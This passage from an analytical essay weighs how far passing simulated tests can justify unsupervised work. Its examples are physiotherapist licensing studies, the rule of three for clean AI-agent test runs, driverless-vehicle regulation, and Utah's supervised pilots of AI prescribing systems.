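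### Physiotherapists tested twice

Licensing bodies can rarely fill in a table like the one above, because they don't see how people who fail would have performed on the job. Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, partly avoided this problem. They had overseas-trained physiotherapists take both simulated and hospital assessments, and withheld the results until each candidate had finished both.

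In the hospital, candidates spent 50 minutes assessing and treating a real patient while two assessors watched. The simulation followed the same timetable and used the same form, with an actor as the patient. In a pilot study, 25 candidates took assessments in both settings, covering three areas of practice. In the main study, 144 candidates took three simulated assessments and one in a hospital. The researchers compared the hospital assessment with the simulated one in the same area.

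| | Pilot study | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of assessments compared | 64 | 144 |
| Same result in both settings | 47 | 84 |
| Passed simulation, failed in hospital | 7 | 24 |
| Failed simulation, passed in hospital | 10 | 36 |
| Correlation between scores | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Odds ratio for passing in hospital | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Moss and colleagues don't report how many people passed one assessment and failed the other, but their match rates, odds ratios and standard errors are enough to reconstruct those numbers.

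The odds ratio of 7.9 makes a simulation pass look more predictive than it is. In the pilot, 22 of the 29 assessments that earned a pass in simulation also earned one in hospital, as did 10 of the 35 that failed in simulation. The chance of a hospital pass was therefore 76 percent after a simulation pass and 29 percent after a fail, a factor of about 2.7. The odds ratio is larger because it divides odds of 22 to 7, or 3.14, by odds of 10 to 25, or 0.4.

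The main study is a better guide than the pilot, and its results are much weaker. Candidates got the same result in the simulation and in hospital 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. More than a third of those who passed the simulation failed in hospital. The pilot correlation of 0.51 matches the average for behaviour with patients in the pooled clinical studies, but it comes from only 25 people, and the analysis treated several results from the same person as if they came from different people.

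The 24 candidates who passed only the simulation may have deserved to pass. The hospital assessment was also a test, with whichever patient was available that day, and two hospital assessments of the same candidate might have disagreed as often as the simulation and the hospital assessment did. The pilot data could help settle this because each candidate took three hospital assessments, although they covered different areas of practice. The simulation also had one advantage as a test of safety, because its assessors could let a mistake run its course, while hospital assessors had to step in if a patient was at risk.

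Moss and colleagues conclude that simulation can successfully identify who is competent to practise. The main study only weakly supports that conclusion, but the Australian Physiotherapy Council also had practical reasons to prefer simulation, and it has used only simulated clinical assessments since April 2019. Waiting times fell from over a year to under two months. A year's delay keeps a competent physiotherapist out of the profession for a year, so a slightly worse test could still be the better policy. To find out, the council would need to follow the people it has licensed since 2019 and compare their work with that of people who passed in hospitals.

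### What 300 clean runs show

An agent's developer can run far more tests than a physiotherapist could sit through. Suppose that an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is found by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 percent, so an agent that handles 2,000 requests a day could still fail 20 times a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs.

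By the same reasoning, a captain who copes with four simulated emergencies could still fail in up to 53 percent of emergencies. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate when n is small.) If an airline is more confident in the captain than that, its confidence must come from the captain's training and record, or from how well the captain handled the four emergencies.

The rule assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. If a developer runs 10 tasks 30 times each and the agent passes every run, the 300 results give strong evidence about those 10 tasks. But they cover a sample of only 10 tasks, so the upper limit on the share of tasks that the agent would fail is about 26 percent.

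The runs must also resemble real work, and Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in a robot simulator carries over to the real robot. Finally, the test must be able to detect failures. If a marker notices only half of them, 300 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 2 percent instead of 1. If the simulator leaves out a kind of failure, the number of runs hardly matters. The smart lights that passed all 240 simulated trials would have had an upper limit of about 1.25 percent on their failure rate, but a camera recorded failures in 17.5 percent of the real trials.

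Developers can also invalidate the calculation by choosing which results to use. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. Releasing that version and quoting its 300 runs would be misleading. Repairing an agent until it passes a fixed set of 300 scenarios is misleading in the same way, so the developer needs new scenarios after the last repair.

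### Driverless vehicles

The rule of three explains why vehicle manufacturers want to use simulation. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its system was no worse, and might have to start again after a major software update. A simulator can cover those miles much more cheaply, if regulators will accept them.

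In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Simulation counts as evidence but is not enough on its own, since the requirements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposals, also include track and real-world testing. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can safely do all the driving, and monitor vehicles after they go on sale.

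Manufacturers also have to justify the simulator itself. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility among its topics. Most licensing bodies have asked less of simulators for people, often accepting realism and expert approval as enough.

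One way to check a simulator is to run the same manoeuvre in it and on a track, then compare the results. This works for emergency braking behind a dummy car, but less well for a pile-up in fog, which nobody can safely stage with real traffic. Manufacturers will therefore have the least evidence about the simulator's accuracy in the situations where they most rely on it. The motoring federation FIA seems right to describe the rules as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

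### Is a pass enough for a narrow task?

On one view, a pass in a simulator can justify unsupervised work if the task is bounded and the test has sampled it well. The argument is that extrapolating from a test is risky mainly when real work contains things the test did not. If the test has covered nearly everything the candidate will meet, little extrapolation is needed, and supervision only adds cost and delay.

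An AI system that prescribes acne treatments in Utah does some of the most narrowly limited work in medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the system, made by Nolla Health, which uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. It treats only adults, prescribes only topical treatments, and does not cover severe acne. A developer could test it on thousands of simulated patients, and many of its mistakes would result in a patient using the wrong cream for a few weeks.

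Someone has to recognise which cases fall inside the boundary, and this may take more judgment than the task itself. Noticing that a rash is not acne is harder than choosing a cream for mild acne, and a test made up entirely of acne patients would not measure that skill. Many of the surgeons who cut the wrong duct also thought they were performing a routine step.

Some boundaries are easy for software to enforce. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's system must block or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, among others. These hard stops work if patients know the answers and give them truthfully, but a patient may not yet know she is pregnant. A defender of this first view could reply that the test should include such patients, along with rashes that look like acne. That is a good reply, but it makes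 "well-sampled" much harder to meet than it first appears.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions written by a doctor. It was originally due to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah now requires 250 for each group of medications. This is sensible because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence of how the system handles antidepressants.

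### Supervised work first

A more cautious view is that a pass should permit only supervised work. The best argument for it is that a supervisor can catch unsafe people who passed before they do much harm. In the invented example, if supervisors identified 30 of the 40 unsafe people who passed and removed nobody who was safe, only about 1.2 percent of those left would be unsafe. A new jet captain's 25 supervised hours serve this purpose.

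Utah's acne pilot follows the same approach. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a sample each week. The state describes the pilot differently. According to the state, two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and lighter review requires at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. Reviews then cover at least 10 percent of cases, weekly at first and later monthly. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since 100 patients with one prescription each can't supply hundreds of cases.

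The number of missed hard stops is more useful than the agreement rate, but it needs a large sample. Suppose that 5 percent of patients should trigger a hard stop. The first 100 patients would include about five of them, and catching all five is compatible with missing up to 45 percent in the long run. Even 500 patients would include only about 25, and catching all of those is still compatible with missing up to 11 percent. A simulator could easily supply 300 such patients, so the state could require no misses on those before the first real prescription.

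Agreement rates have other problems. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases, but the rest could be trivial differences or dangerous mistakes. Physicians may also agree more readily with a recommendation that is already on the screen. Utah's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report a better comparison for Doctronic, whose reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Having the reviewers write down their own decisions before seeing the AI's would be better still.

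A strict threshold can still let a weaker system through. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a third company, Legion Health, which must exceed 98 percent agreement on its first 250 cases, meaning at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would pass about one time in eight. Legion must then reach 99 percent over the next 1,000 cases. The weaker system would almost certainly fail this second stage, but during it physicians review decisions only after patients have received them.

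The main objection to relying on supervision is that supervisors see only the situations that arise, and a captain can fly 25 supervised hours without an emergency. A physician who has approved hundreds of good prescriptions in a row may also stop looking closely, as the radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue would test whether the physicians were still checking.

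Supervision can also make it harder to judge whether a system is ready to work without it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that the system was operating safely and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. Safe operation under supervision is a fair defence of the current phase, but it gives no reason to think the supervision can end.

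### Evidence from the work itself

Others would give most of the weight to evidence from the workplace and treat the simulator pass as little more than an entry requirement. Their best argument is that this avoids most of the chain of premises. A hospital that has watched a surgeon remove 100 gallbladders doesn't need to infer from a box trainer how well the surgeon does it. The American Board of Surgery is moving in this direction with the profile of workplace assessments it will require from 2028.

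Utah also intends to use workplace evidence to decide how much freedom its systems get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes pilots as advancing "on evidence, not on schedule", and a severe adverse event sends the system back to full physician review. The agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, covers only the use described in the company's proposal, and is not a state endorsement. It may not settle the system's legal position. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the system might be a medical device that needs federal review.

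The obvious objection is that the evidence has to come from real patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticises letting companies set their own benchmarks and deploy first while promising to study performance later. He wants regulators to measure risks such as invented facts and unpredictable answers before deployment. Utah's office replies that companies may propose benchmarks but regulators must approve them. Bressman doesn't think an ordinary exam would be enough, since AI models can excel at test questions and still behave unreliably with patients. He favours licensing that combines tests of competence with continuing surveillance. Utah's slides raise the possibility of a similar system, with federally evaluated training followed by a "digital residency" that the state would monitor, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

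Workplace evidence is also much better at revealing some failings than others. Return to the 895 people who passed, of whom 4.5 percent were unsafe. Suppose that unsafe people make a serious error in 5 percent of ordinary cases and safe people in 1 percent, and that a supervisor would notice every one. For someone who completes 100 cases without a serious error, the odds of being unsafe are

(40 / 855) × (0.95¹⁰⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.0008

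The chance that this person is unsafe has fallen from 4.5 percent to less than 0.1 percent. For errors like these, a few months of supervised work are much stronger evidence of whether someone is safe than the original test.

Now suppose instead that the unsafe people do ordinary work perfectly well and fail only in an emergency that arises once in 1,000 cases. A clean record over 100 cases is then almost as likely for them as for anyone else:

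(40 / 855) × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.042

The chance that this person is unsafe has fallen only from 4.5 to 4.1 percent. Nearly all the evidence about the emergency would still come from the simulator, even though a supervisor would naturally feel much more confident after 100 good cases.
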